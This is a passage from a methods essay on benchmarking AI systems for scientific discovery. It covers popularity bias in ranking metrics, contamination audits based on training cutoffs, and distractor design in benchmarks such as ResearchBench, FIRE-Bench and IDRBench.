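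Moon and colleagues illustrate this with a query about places in Quebec whose hidden answer is the town of Rosemère. The model ranked it 146th. Removing 137 other places that the graph lists as being in Quebec moved it up to 9th. Seven of the eight places still above it were also in Quebec, although the graph did not list them there. Removing those as well moved Rosemère to 2nd. The reciprocal rank rose from 0.007 to 0.11 and then to 0.50, although the model's list never changed. The standard correction makes only the first set of removals, because it relies on what the graph records.

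### Popular answers in knowledge graphs

Knowledge graphs are also useful for studying the effect of popularity because anyone can count an entity's links, a number called its degree, whereas outsiders usually can't count how often a finding appears in a language model's training data. The models in these studies are much simpler than language models, so the results show what can happen in a ranking test, but the size of the effect may differ for language models.

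In *Toward Degree Bias in Embedding-Based Knowledge Graph Completion*, Shomer, Jin and colleagues (2023) examined the model TuckER on FB15k-237, a standard graph of general facts. Its MRR rose sharply with the number of training triples that had the hidden entity as their answer, and depended much less on the popularity of the entity named in the question.

The most important factor was how often the entity had been the answer for the same relation. When the researchers held this number roughly constant, the entity's appearances with other relations made little difference. If the same pattern held for the supplement question, fish oil would benefit mainly from the number of conditions it is recorded as treating, and less from how often it is mentioned overall.

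A test can also reward popularity through the way it selects questions. In a common test called link prediction, the evaluator hides some of a graph's links and mixes them with random pairs of unconnected entities. The system has to score the real links higher. If fish oil has 200 links and the algal extract has two, a link chosen at random is 100 times as likely to involve fish oil. But an evaluator who picks entities at random for the false pairs is equally likely to pick either supplement. Popular entities are therefore more common among the right answers than among the wrong ones.

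Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task*, measured how much a system could gain from this. They tested a simple method that multiplies the degrees of the two entities and ignores everything else about the graph. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a real link scores higher than a false one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. Across 90 graphs, the method averaged 0.83 and ranked 13th of 26 methods, ahead of several advanced ones.

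A short derivation shows why it does so well. Suppose that the logarithms of the degrees follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the degrees of linked entities are otherwise unrelated. The formula in Aiyappa and colleagues then simplifies to

AUC = Φ(σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If every entity has the same degree, σ is 0 and the AUC is 0.5. If σ is 1, the AUC is 0.84, although the method knows nothing except popularity.

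The researchers then chose the false pairs so that popular entities were as common in them as in the real links. The simple method's average fell to 0.54, the lowest of all 26 methods. One neural network rose from 14th to 2nd, and another method fell from 2nd to 10th.

A more recent study, *Link prediction in complex networks via fusing node centrality and local similarity* (2026), repeated the comparison and changed only the false pairs. The degree-only score fell from 0.774 to 0.508. Two stronger methods kept most of their accuracy but switched order, with one falling from 0.922 to 0.853 and the other from 0.926 to 0.842. A small lead on the original test could therefore have come from popularity alone.

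Not every study finds that models do better on popular entities. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Topological Perspective on Demystifying GNN-Based Link Prediction Performance*, tested neural networks on a collaboration network, where accuracy fell as degree (an entity's number of links) rose, and on a citation network, where accuracy rose and then fell. They also showed that some measures are automatically higher for popular entities. For example, precision, the share of suggestions that are correct, rises with degree even for an untrained model, because an entity with more links has more possible right answers.

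The two sets of results may be compatible, because the 2023 study of neural networks grouped its results by the entity in the question, and that entity's popularity also mattered less in the work on TuckER. The popularity of the answer is more relevant to a test of retrieval bias. But the disagreement is a good reason to measure the effect in each new test instead of assuming it.

Popularity can also decide which model wins on MRR. *How Sharp and Bias-Robust is a Model?* (Moon and Ko, 2026) compares two models, RotatE and RNNLogic. RotatE did better in every popularity group except the most popular one, but RNNLogic still had the higher overall MRR. This is close to what happened with systems A and B.

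Their proposed solution, PROBE, gives less weight to queries with popular answers. The weight of a query is

w = 1 / (ε + δ)^β

where δ is the number of training triples that contain the answer, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and β controls how strongly the score favours rare answers. The final score is a weighted average, the sum of each query's weight times its score divided by the sum of the weights. When β is 0, every query counts equally.

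For example, an answer that appears in 10 training triples counts about 6 times as much as one that appears in 1,000 when β = 0.4, and about 40 times as much when β = 0.8.

PROBE also has a setting α that controls how steeply scores fall with rank r. PROBE starts from 1/r^α and rescales it so that last place scores 0. At α = 1 and β = 0, the score is almost the same as MRR. Before rescaling, fourth place scores 0.50 at α = 0.5, compared with 0.25 at α = 1.

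Weighting changed the order of the models. On WN18RR, a graph of relationships between words, the unweighted scores of four models ranged from 0.482 for RNNLogic to 0.464 for RotatE. At β = 0.8, RotatE moved from last to first with 0.375, and pLogicNet fell from second to last with 0.354. This shows that the original order depended on treating all answers equally, but the differences are too small to be strong evidence that RotatE is better.

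In their later and larger study, Moon and colleagues also considered how often an answer appears with the relation in the question. For example, Barack Obama appears in many triples, but rarely in ones about membership of a sports team. The researchers multiplied two weights, one based on the entity's share of all entries in the graph and the other on the share of its triples that involve the relation. If ε is small enough to ignore, the product depends only on how often the entity and relation occur together, which is close to the factor that Shomer and colleagues found most important.

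In both versions of PROBE, TuckER leads on FB15k-237 without weighting and pLogicNet leads at β = 0.8. On WN18RR at β = 0.8, however, pLogicNet ranks last of four models in the first study and first of six in the second. How each study defines popularity may explain part of this, but pLogicNet's unweighted scores also differ between the studies (0.474 and 0.496). An evaluator should therefore not treat a single weighted ranking as conclusive.

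### What the alternatives repair

Popularity weights can reverse the result for systems A and B. Suppose each documented answer is 100 times as common in the training data as each held-out one. At β = 0.4, each held-out query counts 6.3 times as much as a documented one, and A's score falls to 0.40 while B's stays at 0.50. B scores higher than A only when β is above about 0.31. Moon and Ko recommend values above 0.4 when rare facts matter, but an evaluator should choose the value before seeing the results.

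Weights are also hard to apply to language models. The evaluator rarely has the training data, and citation counts, as noted earlier, are a poor substitute. If an answer's name never appears in the training data, δ is 0 and the weight depends entirely on ε. At β = 0.8, the weight is about 40 if ε is 0.01 and about 250 if ε is 0.001. An arbitrary constant could therefore let a few queries about completely new things dominate the score.

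Recall at k is a simpler measure, the share of known correct answers that appear in the top k places. With k = 10, A scores 0.80 and B scores 1.00. Recall at 10 suits a laboratory that can test ten candidates and has no need to test the best ones first. But whether A or B scores higher depends on k. With k = 1, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0, and with k = 50 they tie.

Recall at k also penalises a list less for including true ideas that are missing from the answer key. If three such ideas come before fish oil, the list still gets full marks at k = 10. But it would also get full marks with three useless ideas in their place, so the measure gives no credit for the unlisted discoveries.

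Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), the measure used in the search tests described earlier, lowers the value of an answer more gradually as its rank falls. It can also give credit for several answers of different quality. With a single correct answer at rank r, the formula is

nDCG = 1 / log₂(r + 1)

so 2nd place scores 0.63 and 50th place scores 0.18. A still wins over all 100 queries, by 0.84 to 0.63. If the evaluator gives the two groups equal weight, B now wins by 0.63 to 0.59, the opposite of the result with MRR. The choice between two reasonable formulas can therefore decide a close comparison, which is another reason to report the groups separately.

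The table applies these measures to the two worked examples. The last column shows the score for one query when the published answer ranks fourth, behind three true ideas that are missing from the answer key.

| Measure | System A | System B | Published answer in 4th place |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRR, all queries | 0.804 | 0.500 | 0.25 |
| MRR, held-out queries only | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| MRR with popularity weights, β = 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
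| Recall at 10 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| nDCG | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.43 |

Reporting the groups separately shows A's weakness most clearly and requires no choice of weights. But it needs findings that the models have not seen, and the key stays incomplete. nDCG could reward the three unlisted ideas if experts graded them and added them to the key. The experts would be grading how promising the ideas look, though, because nobody knows yet whether they work.

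A different approach is to score how unexpected an answer is. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLMs for Serendipity Discovery in Knowledge Graphs*, built a test called SerenQA around drug repurposing, the search for new uses of existing drugs. It divides the answers to each question into an existing set, E, and a serendipity set, S, and scores the division as

RNS = α × relevance + β × novelty + γ × surprise

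The weights α, β and γ here are unrelated to those in PROBE. Relevance is higher when the two sets are closer together in a numerical map of the graph. Novelty is one minus the mutual information between the sets, so it is higher when S repeats less of the information in E. Surprise measures how much the sets' probability distributions differ, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

To build the test, the researchers took the known answers to 1,529 questions from a large medical knowledge graph. For each question, they assigned about a fifth of the answers, and always at least one, to the serendipity set. They chose these answers in three ways: with scores from four language models, with experts who refined those models' rankings, and with the RNS formula. They then removed links from the graph so that the serendipitous answers were no longer directly available. A language model had to start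 from the existing answers and explore the graph to find the others.

DeepSeek-V3 scored 79% on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, when it only had to retrieve answers one link away. When it had to find the serendipitous answers in the experts' version, its best hit rate was 9.5%, the highest of any model. Current models are much stronger, so these figures are out of date. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of memory from the effect of difficulty. DeepSeek-V3's F1 score on ordinary retrieval fell to 11% when the answer was two links away, so it struggled with longer searches even when the answers didn't need to be surprising.

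SerenQA separates expected from unexpected answers, which MRR cannot do. But all of its serendipitous answers came from an existing graph, and deleting a link from the graph does not delete it from a language model's memory. One of the paper's examples is Journavx, a non-opioid painkiller that US regulators approved in 2025. A model trained after the approval could recall this answer from its training data.

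The RNS formula also measures where answers sit in the graph, not whether they are true, so a false idea could be relevant, novel and surprising. The experts' version and the formula's version agree closely (correlations of around 99%), but this isn't independent support for the formula, because the researchers tuned its weights to match the experts.

### Finding evidence that already exists

MRR remains a good measure when the user needs only one known answer. For example, a scientist may remember a result and want the paper that reported it. This task requires recall, and a system succeeds if it ranks that paper first.

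In *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism*, Wang, Shaulsky and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind for *Dictyostelium*, a social amoeba that biologists use to study how cells move and develop. Curators of a *Dictyostelium* database write short statements about its genes and cite a paper for each statement. The researchers turned 1,656 of these statements into queries. For each query, a system had to find the cited paper among 20,447 abstracts.

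Their main measure was MRR@10, which is MRR with no credit for results below tenth place. They say it measures how well a system retrieves known cited evidence, not whether it finds every relevant article. The answer key can support this claim, which is narrower than the one a discovery test would make.

The systems first collected 1,000 candidate papers and then ranked them. The researchers judged the first stage by recall at k, because the second stage can only rank papers that the first has found. They judged the final ranking by MRR@10, because a reader will look at only a few papers.

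The keyword method BM25 scored 0.593. Combining it with a search by meaning gave 0.568, and the best reordering model raised the score to 0.707. The researchers resampled the queries 10,000 times to check that a few lucky queries did not explain this improvement. The gain over BM25 was 11.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.8 to 13.0. A test with 20 held-out findings would usually give a much wider interval.

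MRR also helped show why searches failed. One statement used the gene name DetA, while the cited paper called the gene DET1. Adding DET1 to the query moved the paper from 39th place to 1st with one of the reordering models. In other cases, the abstract did not contain the evidence for the statement. Adding the full text of the papers to the search raised MRR@10 for these queries from 0.16 to 0.39.

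The answer key is incomplete here too. Another paper may support a statement as well as the cited one does, so a system that ranks that paper first loses marks unfairly. A few citations may not support their statements at all. But the user in this case is looking for published evidence, so a person can correct the key by reading the higher-ranked paper, without running an experiment.

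## Choosing test findings the model has not read

To score documented and held-out findings separately, an evaluator has to know which are which. Evaluators usually go by date, because a model cannot have learned a finding from a paper published after its training ended. Researchers in literature-based discovery used dates this way long before language models, and their experience also shows how a large answer key can go wrong.

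### Time-slicing

In time-slicing, the evaluator picks a cutoff year, gives the system only literature published before then, and treats connections that first appear later as the right answers. Moreau (2023), in *Literature-based discovery*, traces the idea to a system from 2001. The main advantage of time-slicing over replicating Swanson's discoveries is that a test can have thousands of answers instead of a handful, and nobody has picked them to suit a particular method.

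Preiss and Stevenson (2017), in *Quantifying and filtering knowledge generated by literature based discovery*, ran a large test of this kind with a cutoff at the end of 2005. They built the answer key with SemRep, a program that extracts relations such as "hemofiltration treats digoxin overdose" from medical abstracts. They collected the relations in abstracts from 2006 to 2015 and removed every pair of terms that had been related in earlier abstracts. This left 1,193,495 new pairs.

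Their system followed the ABC model and, after merging synonyms, proposed about 1.05 billion pairs, which included 44% of the answer key. The best filter dropped links between two terms that each had very many connections. It cut the list to 131 million pairs, which included 18% of the key. About one in 600 of these remaining pairs matched the key.

The other 599 were not necessarily false, because this answer key is also incomplete. Preiss and Stevenson point out that some true connections may still have been undiscovered in 2015, and that others are too obvious for anyone to publish.

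The answer key can also contain answers that are not discoveries. Many time-sliced tests count any two terms that appear together for the first time as a correct answer. Moreau gives the examples of Ebola virus with professional burnout, which probably appeared together by chance, and Alzheimer's disease with "elderly", which is uninformative. A system that scores well on such a key is good at predicting which terms will appear together, but this ability may be only weakly related to finding useful ideas.

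Preiss and Stevenson required a stated relation, which should remove many chance pairings. But SemRep also extracts "hemofiltration treats patients" from the same sentence about digoxin overdose. In an answer key built this way, the first abstract to report that a new drug treats patients would add a "discovery".

A system can also arrive at a real discovery through meaningless connections. When Preiss and Stevenson ran their system on records from 1960 to 1985 with synonyms merged, only two terms connected fish oil to Raynaud's disease, "operating theatre" and "set of teeth". A test that checks only the final pair would have counted this as a success.

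### Applying dates to a language model

Deleting later records does not change what a language model has already learned, so the evaluator has to look for findings that are newer than the model. The work has six steps:

1. Fix the exact model version and note its stated training cutoff.
2. Collect findings published after that date.
3. Look for preprints, talks and earlier partial reports of each finding.
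4. Block later documents from the assistant's search tool.
5. Run a recall audit, which checks how much the model can say about each test paper from memory.
6. Exclude the findings that fail, and report how many were lost at each step.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MOOSE-CHEM*, built an early test on this principle. They tested GPT-4o, whose training data ran to October 2023, on 51 chemistry and materials science papers that first appeared online in 2024. Nearly all the papers were from Nature, Science or Nature's sister journals. Chemistry PhD students divided each paper into its background, its hypothesis, and its "inspirations", the existing ideas applied to the problem to form the hypothesis. They also checked that the background did not give away the hypothesis or the inspirations.

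In the most realistic version, the system received the background and 300 papers to search, which included the sources of the inspirations. Experts then compared its best proposals with the published hypotheses. For 21 of the 51 papers, at least one proposal used two or more of the key points in a similar way. No proposal fully matched the published hypothesis, and for six papers the proposals contained none of the key points.

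One published hypothesis was that a nitrogen-doped ruthenium electrode can add deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, to certain ring-shaped molecules. The system proposed ruthenium particles in nitrogen-doped graphene, and an expert gave the proposal credit for the ruthenium and for using heavy water as the deuterium source. The match is impressive if GPT-4o had read nothing about the work, but a conference abstract from mid-2023 could have supplied both points, and the paper's publication date would not show this. Choosing papers that first appeared online in 2024 rules out earlier preprints of the same paper, but not talks, theses or earlier results from the same laboratory.

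Medical research is often mentioned online even longer before its results are published. Suppose a trial of the algal extract is published in June 2026, and the model's training cutoff is December 2025. Researchers usually enter a clinical trial in a public registry before they enrol patients, so a page that names both the extract and Raynaud's disease may have been online since 2024. The page would not contain a result, but a model that had read it could rank the extract highly just because someone had thought it worth testing.

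The evaluator should therefore date a finding from the earliest public document that links the question to the answer. If earlier papers, such as the animal-feed studies on blood viscosity, contain only the separate pieces, the finding can stay in the test, because the task is to join those pieces. The evaluator should still note which pieces had been published, since a finding that needs one obvious step is much easier to reach than one that needs three.

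### Keeping the answer out of the search results

A finding the model has never read is no use as a test if the assistant can look it up. The safest solution is to restrict searches to a fixed collection of papers. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaScientist*, tested systems that write research proposals in machine learning. They turned off internet access and let every system search the same offline collection, limited to papers from before January 1, 2026. The systems had to propose solutions to problems taken from papers published after that date.

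The question can also reveal the answer. A language model wrote each problem statement from the full text of the target paper, so it could have included hints about the solution. Liu and colleagues read 50 of the statements alongside their source papers and found no hints.

A fixed library is harder to impose on a commercial agent that comes with its own search tool. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a research question from a published machine-learning paper and asked them to design experiments, run them and draw conclusions. An agent could have searched for the paper instead of working out the answer. The researchers considered blocking particular web pages but found this technically infeasible for proprietary agents. They read the agents' logs and found no case of an agent looking up the source paper.

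Reading the agent's logs is a reasonable fallback if they record every page it opened. Another warning sign that the model has read the finding is an answer containing details that were not in the question, such as the brand name of an extract or the exact dose in the trial. A date filter on an ordinary search engine protects less well than a fixed library, because a web page first published in 2020 may keep that date after someone adds a result from 2026. Entries in chemical and protein databases change in the same way.

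### A recall audit of 849 papers

Dates and search controls don't show what is in the model's weights. In *Priced Guidance*, Wen, Ma and Liang (2026) checked this before measuring how much help language models need to arrive at the ideas in new deep-learning papers. They used the top paper from each of the daily lists of popular papers on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The audit gives a model only a paper's title and asks for the paper's research problem, method, technical approach and findings. If the title contains a colon, the researchers keep only the part before it, because subtitles often describe the method. A second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, compares the answer with a summary of the paper and scores their agreement from 0 to 100.

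To see how the score behaves, Wen and colleagues first ran the audit with Claude Opus 5 on 849 papers from May 2023 to August 2026. Recall was high for papers up to November 2025, but the monthly mean fell from 87.9 that month to 52.6 in December. They set the threshold for conspicuous recall at 80 and excluded any paper on which any audited model reached it. This left 40 papers from March and April 2026 for developing their method and 87 from May to early September for the final test.

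A curve like this can show that a developer's stated training cutoff is too early. If recall stays high for months after that date, the model has learned from later text, perhaps in a later stage of training. A stated cutoff that is too late is harder to detect. Few other documents in the training data will have repeated a paper that appeared just before the real cutoff, so the model may recall it poorly. The December fall therefore shows when Opus 5 stops recalling papers well, which may be earlier than the date of the last paper in its training data.

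The December figure could also be an average of two very different groups. On the 87 test papers, Opus 5 had a mean of 22.7, which is roughly what it can achieve by guessing if it has read none of them. Suppose it remembered some of the December papers as well as those from November, and the rest no better than the test papers. The share it remembered would then be

(52.6 − 22.7) / (87.9 − 22.7) = 0.46

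or nearly half. An evaluator who treated December as safely past the cutoff would have had a badly contaminated test. Wen and colleagues left three months between the fall in recall and their first development paper, and five months before their first test paper.

### Where to set the threshold

This gap protects the test at least as much as the threshold does. Suppose that no unread paper reaches a score of 80, and that the scores of papers the model has read are normally distributed with a mean of 88 and a standard deviation of 10. About 21% of the papers it has read would then score below 80 and pass the audit.

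If the model has read 50 of 100 candidate papers, about 11 of those 50 pass along with the 50 unread ones, so more than one in six of the papers that pass are contaminated. If it has read only five of the 100, about one of them passes, and the contaminated share is close to 1%. The same threshold therefore gives a much better test with papers from a few months after the cutoff than with papers from near it.

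Lowering the threshold to 50 would exclude more of the papers the model has read, but also some it has not, because a strong model can work out a good deal from a descriptive title. The papers it guesses best are likely to be the most predictable, so excluding them would leave test findings that are harder to predict than those in the field as a whole.

An evaluator can measure both errors instead of picking a round number as the threshold. Papers that appeared after the model's release cannot be in its training data, so their scores show how high the model can score by guessing. Papers from well before the training cutoff show how often the audit misses a paper the model has probably read. If the main result changes little at thresholds of 80, 60 and 40, the choice of threshold does not matter much.

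The number of papers the audit excludes is also useful evidence, because if it is large, the calculation above suggests that the audit missed others. *Priced Guidance* does not report this number, and it gives 87 as both the number of test candidates and the number left after screening. The audit had 15 to 25 papers a month, so 87 papers in just over four months is about what we would expect if the screening removed few or none.

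The audit also has to cover the same version of the model as the experiment. The audit's results list Fable 5, while the main experiment tested Fable 5.1. Even a small update can change the results a lot. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model and differ in their later training, yet GLM-5.3 needed only about half as much information to reach the general direction of the development papers. Memory of those papers is unlikely to explain the difference, because GLM-5.3's mean audit score on them was only 9.9, but ruling it out required an audit of GLM-5.3 itself.

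### What a title cannot reveal

A model may have learned a finding without associating it with the paper's title. Its training data may have included a blog post about the method, a preprint with a different title, or a registry entry like the one in the algal example. Liu and colleagues, who also used titles, acknowledge that a title-based probe cannot detect "latent, paraphrased, or method-level memory".

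The score also depends on how willing a model is to guess. On the test papers, GPT-5.6 Sol had a mean score of 27.3 and GPT-6 Astra had a mean of 1.5. Astra probably could have made reasonable guesses from the titles, since it performed about as well as the best models in the main experiment. It more likely scored low because it declined to describe papers it did not recognise. If a model answers only when it is sure, partial memories could go undetected, so the prompt should always include an instruction to give a best guess.

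In a ranking test, the evaluator can check more directly by asking the model which supplements researchers have studied for Raynaud's disease, without giving a title. If the model names the algal extract, the evaluator has to read its explanation. If the model mentions a trial of the extract, the finding is no longer held out. If it suggests the extract because of its effect on blood viscosity, it may have worked out the link for itself, and the finding should stay in the test.

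### How much a small check can show

Liu and colleagues ran a much smaller recall audit. They drew ten papers at random from those published after their January 2026 cutoff and asked each of five models to describe each paper from its title. None of the 50 answers showed knowledge of the paper.

All five models saw the same ten papers, so the check provides only ten observations for each model. If a model could recall a share p of all the papers, it would recall none of the ten with probability (1 − p)¹⁰. This probability is 35% when p is 10%, so the check would often miss that much contamination. At the usual 95% level, the result rules out only shares above about 26%, which would be about 72 of the 277 papers in the final test for a single model.

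The check matters more than usual here because the January cutoff applied to the library and not to the models. Four of the five models came out between March and May 2026, so their training data could include papers from after the cutoff. Liu and colleagues say their results do not prove that the models were unaware of the target papers. Auditing all 277 test papers would have taken 1,385 queries, a small addition for a study that had already generated and scored thousands of proposals.

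### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

Another way to check for contamination is to leave the older findings in the test and see whether a system does better on them. Wang and colleagues did this with the 30 main tasks in FIRE-Bench, using an agent running on either o4-mini or GPT-5. They used F1 to score how well the claims in each conclusion matched the paper's findings. They also grouped the tasks by difficulty, because older papers might pose easier questions.

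| Model | Difficulty | Before cutoff (tasks) | After cutoff (tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Easy | 58.9 (2) | 42.1 (5) |
| o4-mini | Medium | 31.9 (5) | 33.6 (8) |
| o4-mini | Hard | 15.4 (2) | 24.8 (8) |
| GPT-5 | Easy | 62.3 (6) | 61.6 (1) |
| GPT-5 | Medium | 44.5 (7) | 23.1 (6) |
| GPT-5 | Hard | 22.6 (5) | 31.0 (5) |

GPT-5's average score across all tasks is about 15 points lower after the cutoff, but six of its seven easy tasks came before the cutoff. If each level of difficulty counts equally, the drop shrinks to about 5 points.

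Wang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for older papers and cautiously concluded that there was no strong sign of contamination. Each group had so few tasks that the study could have missed a large effect. On the medium tasks, GPT-5 scored 21 points lower on papers from after the cutoff. If the spreads reported with these averages are standard deviations between tasks, the standard error of that drop is about 11 points, and the data are consistent with anything from no drop to one of more than 40 points.

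FIRE-Bench also argues that its design limits the value of memory, because an agent still has to write code, run it and draw conclusions from the output. This is a fair point, though an agent that remembers the conclusion may find it easier to choose the right experiment. The argument offers little reassurance about a test that requires only a ranked list.

Even a large study can find no drop in accuracy on papers from after a model's training cutoff when the earlier papers were in its training data. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 multi-step questions from mathematics and physics papers posted over 26 months, then put them to eight models with different training cutoffs. Accuracy averaged 2.19 percentage points higher on papers from after the cutoff, the opposite of what we would expect from contamination.

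The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts of some of the same papers. They tested three models with three scoring methods, and scores fell after the cutoff in eight of the nine comparisons. The falls were small, at most 2.3 points, but on a separate collection of mathematics papers they ranged from 2 to 6.6 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that rewriting the material can make it hard for a model to connect a question with what it has read.

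Remembering a finding may affect a model's results in one question format even if it has no effect in another. If memory doesn't raise the score on the rewritten questions, it does no harm there. But "Which supplement eases Raynaud's disease?" is closer to filling in a blank than to a multi-step derivation, so a null result on complex questions is weak evidence that memory won't affect a ranking test.

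### When later findings are easier

Accuracy may have risen after the cutoff because later papers lead to easier questions, or because they are more predictable, for example if a field has settled into making small changes to one popular method. Either effect could cancel out a real advantage from memory on earlier papers.

An evaluator can separate the two effects with an older model. Suppose the older model's training ended in October 2023 and the newer one's in July 2024. Both answer questions about papers from between those dates, which only the newer model could have read, and about papers from after July 2024, which neither could have read. The advantage from memory is then

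(newer model on middle papers − newer model on late papers) − (older model on middle papers − older model on late papers)

Suppose the newer model scores 27% on both sets. On its own, this looks like a clean result. But if the older model scores 20% on the middle papers and 24% on the late ones, the late questions are about 4 points easier. The newer model should have improved by about the same amount, so the calculation gives

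(27 − 27) − (20 − 24) = 4

Memory may therefore add about 4 points on the middle papers. The method assumes that the late questions are easier by the same amount for both models, which is more plausible when the models are similar in ability.

Easier findings also distort a test that uses only late papers, because a high score may reflect predictable answers. Yang and colleagues noticed that many of their chemistry hypotheses made fairly small changes to existing methods. They also noticed that a well-informed research question could hint at the answer, so they wrote a stricter version of each background without such hints. If an old or weak model also does well on a set of findings, the set is probably too easy to show much about discovery.

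### Replacing the findings as models change

A set of findings is no longer held out once developers train new models on later text. The 51 papers in MOOSE-Chem were new to GPT-4o, but they date from 2024, and Opus 5 recalls machine-learning papers well up to November 2025. Running the same papers on a current model would mainly test it on findings already in its training data. The score would probably rise, and an evaluator could easily mistake the rise for progress in discovery.

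A test stays useful for less time once it is published, because its questions and answers are then online together. Liu and colleagues have released their collection of decomposed papers, which links research problems to their published solutions. A model trained on this collection could learn the solutions without having read the original papers.

Wang and colleagues plan to keep FIRE-Bench current by adding tasks regularly and numbering the versions. New tasks help only if their source papers are newer than the models under test, and combining them with the old tasks would still leave some findings the models may have read. The evaluator also needs to run both older and newer models on the new tasks, because comparing last year's model on last year's findings with this year's model on new ones would be misleading if the new set is easier. This is impossible if the developer has withdrawn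 the older model, so it helps to include at least one model with downloadable weights from the start.

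## Choosing wrong answers, baselines and controls

A finding absent from every model's training data still makes a poor test if the wrong answers, called distractors, are easy to reject. Suppose a model has to rank candidates for treating Raynaud's disease, and the algal extract competes with a bridge design, a tax rule and a sorting algorithm. Any model will rank the extract first because it is the only candidate that could be a treatment. If the distractors are ginger, zinc and vitamin C, ranking the extract first requires some knowledge of the disease. But ginger might turn out to work, and then the answer key would penalise a model for a good answer.

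### Distractors at three distances

In *ResearchBench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of distractors matters, using 1,386 papers from 12 disciplines, all published in 2024 or later. A language model divided each paper into its research question, a summary of earlier work, its hypothesis and its inspirations (here, cited papers), a task chemistry students had done for MOOSE-Chem. Specialists checked 62 of these breakdowns and found no major problem in 92% of them.

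The model under test reads the question and the summary, then looks for the inspirations among 75 papers, each shown as a title and abstract. Two or three are true inspirations. The rest are distractors with three levels of closeness to the target paper: papers that it cites or whose titles resemble its own, other papers from the same discipline, and random papers from other disciplines.

The model selects papers in two rounds. It first sees five groups of 15 papers and keeps three from each, then picks three of the 15 that remain. A model that guessed would keep 20% of the true inspirations after the first round and 4% after the second. The table shows the share that GPT-4o, the best of the 12 models, kept.

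| Type of paper | Kept after round 1 | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|
| True inspirations | 83.4% | 45.7% |
| Close distractors (cited, or similar title) | 54.9% | 10.0% |
| Same discipline | 9.8% | 0.5% |
| Other disciplines | 2.1% | 0.09% |

GPT-4o was about 110 times as likely to end up with a given close distractor as with one from another discipline. The second round was also harder than the first, although GPT-4o kept three papers out of 15 in both. It kept 83% of the true inspirations in the first round but only 55% of those (45.7/83.4) in the second, when most of the remaining distractors were close ones.

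These figures suggest a better baseline than random guessing. A system that recognised only the topic could discard the two more distant groups and choose at random among the 27 or so papers left. It would find about 3/27, or 11%, of the true inspirations. GPT-4o found four times as many, so it was doing more than matching topics. If all the distractors had been random, matching topics might have been almost enough to find the true inspirations.

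Close distractors may not be wrong answers. The target paper cites many of them, so some may have contributed to its idea, and others could lead to a different good idea. The specialists checked the inspirations that the language model extracted, but not whether the distractors were wrong.

ResearchBench also has models compare a paper's hypothesis with each of 15 distractors, which a language model composed from wrong or incomplete inspirations. Each pair is shown in both orders. Llama-3.1-8B changed its choice when the order was reversed on 92% of the pairs, so order affected its choices far more than content did. Style could also matter, because the true hypothesis comes from a finished paper and the distractors do not. An evaluator can check for this by hiding the research question. If the model still picks the true hypothesis in well over half of the pairs, it is relying on something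 other than how well the hypothesis fits the question.

### New associations or familiar ones

Liu and colleagues conclude that models can find inspirations "beyond established associations". They reason that if a hypothesis is new, nobody should have known that its inspiration was related to the question, so a model that finds the inspiration has made a connection that scientists had missed.

But they also write that models prefer close distractors because nearby papers often occur together in training data. This weakens the first claim, because the true inspirations are cited papers too, and many are probably just as close, so the same co-occurrence could lead a model to the right answers. Their review of 100 failures fits their explanation. In 56, the model had judged relevance only by overlap in the title or abstract, and in 23 it had missed a useful paper from another discipline that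 used different terms.

The two statements can both be true, and ResearchBench cannot separate them. An evaluator could do so by counting the earlier papers that mention both the question's topic and the inspiration's topic, then reporting the hit rate separately for pairs that no earlier paper mentions together. A high hit rate on those pairs would support the claim about new associations. A low one would suggest that models rely on co-occurrence, although those pairs may also be harder because the ideas are further apart.

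The researchers ruled out a simpler explanation, that the models remembered the target papers. They repeated the test on papers published after July 2024, later than any training cutoff the developers had stated, and no model's final hit rate changed by more than one percentage point. This is good evidence about the target papers, but the inspirations are older, and any text that links them to the question is still in the training data.

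Scores for ranking hypotheses changed more. GPT-4o got 27% of pairs right in both orders on the full set and 35% on the later papers. Liu and colleagues attribute such differences to normal variation between samples, but nine of the 11 models improved, so the later papers may have had easier distractors. The comparison also understates the difference between early and later papers, because the full set includes the later ones. If they make up half of it, the real difference is twice as large.

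### When a distractor is a good idea

*IDRBench* (Shen, de Sousa and colleagues, 2026) used random distractors to test interdisciplinary research. It contains 335 triplets, each with a paper that joins two fields, plus one paper it cites from each field. In one triplet, a paper about diagnosing brain tumours in children cites one paper from quantitative biology and one from computer science. Two experts had to agree on every triplet.

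In the ranking task, a model receives one of the cited papers and a list of 30 others. The list contains the second cited paper and random papers from different disciplines. The score is MRR. A random order would score

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/30) / 30 = 0.13

and the models scored between 0.45 and 0.66.

Topic alone could explain some of that gap. Nearly 55% of the triplets link computer science and engineering to biology, physics or a field such as medicine. Suppose the model receives a biology paper and five of the 30 candidates are about computing. A system that ranked those five first, in random order, would score 0.46 on average without checking whether any of them suited the biology paper.

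Random distractors can also be valid answers. For a related task in which models judge one pair of papers at a time, Shen and colleagues asked three people to rate 70 random pairs and estimated that 5.8% could plausibly form a good interdisciplinary idea. A ranking list has 29 distractors. If the same rate applies and the distractors are independent, the average list contains 1.7 valid alternatives, and 82% of lists contain at least one.

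A perfect judge of ideas would have no reason to prefer the published pair to the other valid ones. If it ranked all the valid papers first, in random order, it would score only about 0.70. The best model scored 0.66, so a better model may have almost no room to score higher with this answer key. The estimate is rough, since 5.8% of 70 is about four pairs, and the true rate could be from about 2% to 14%.

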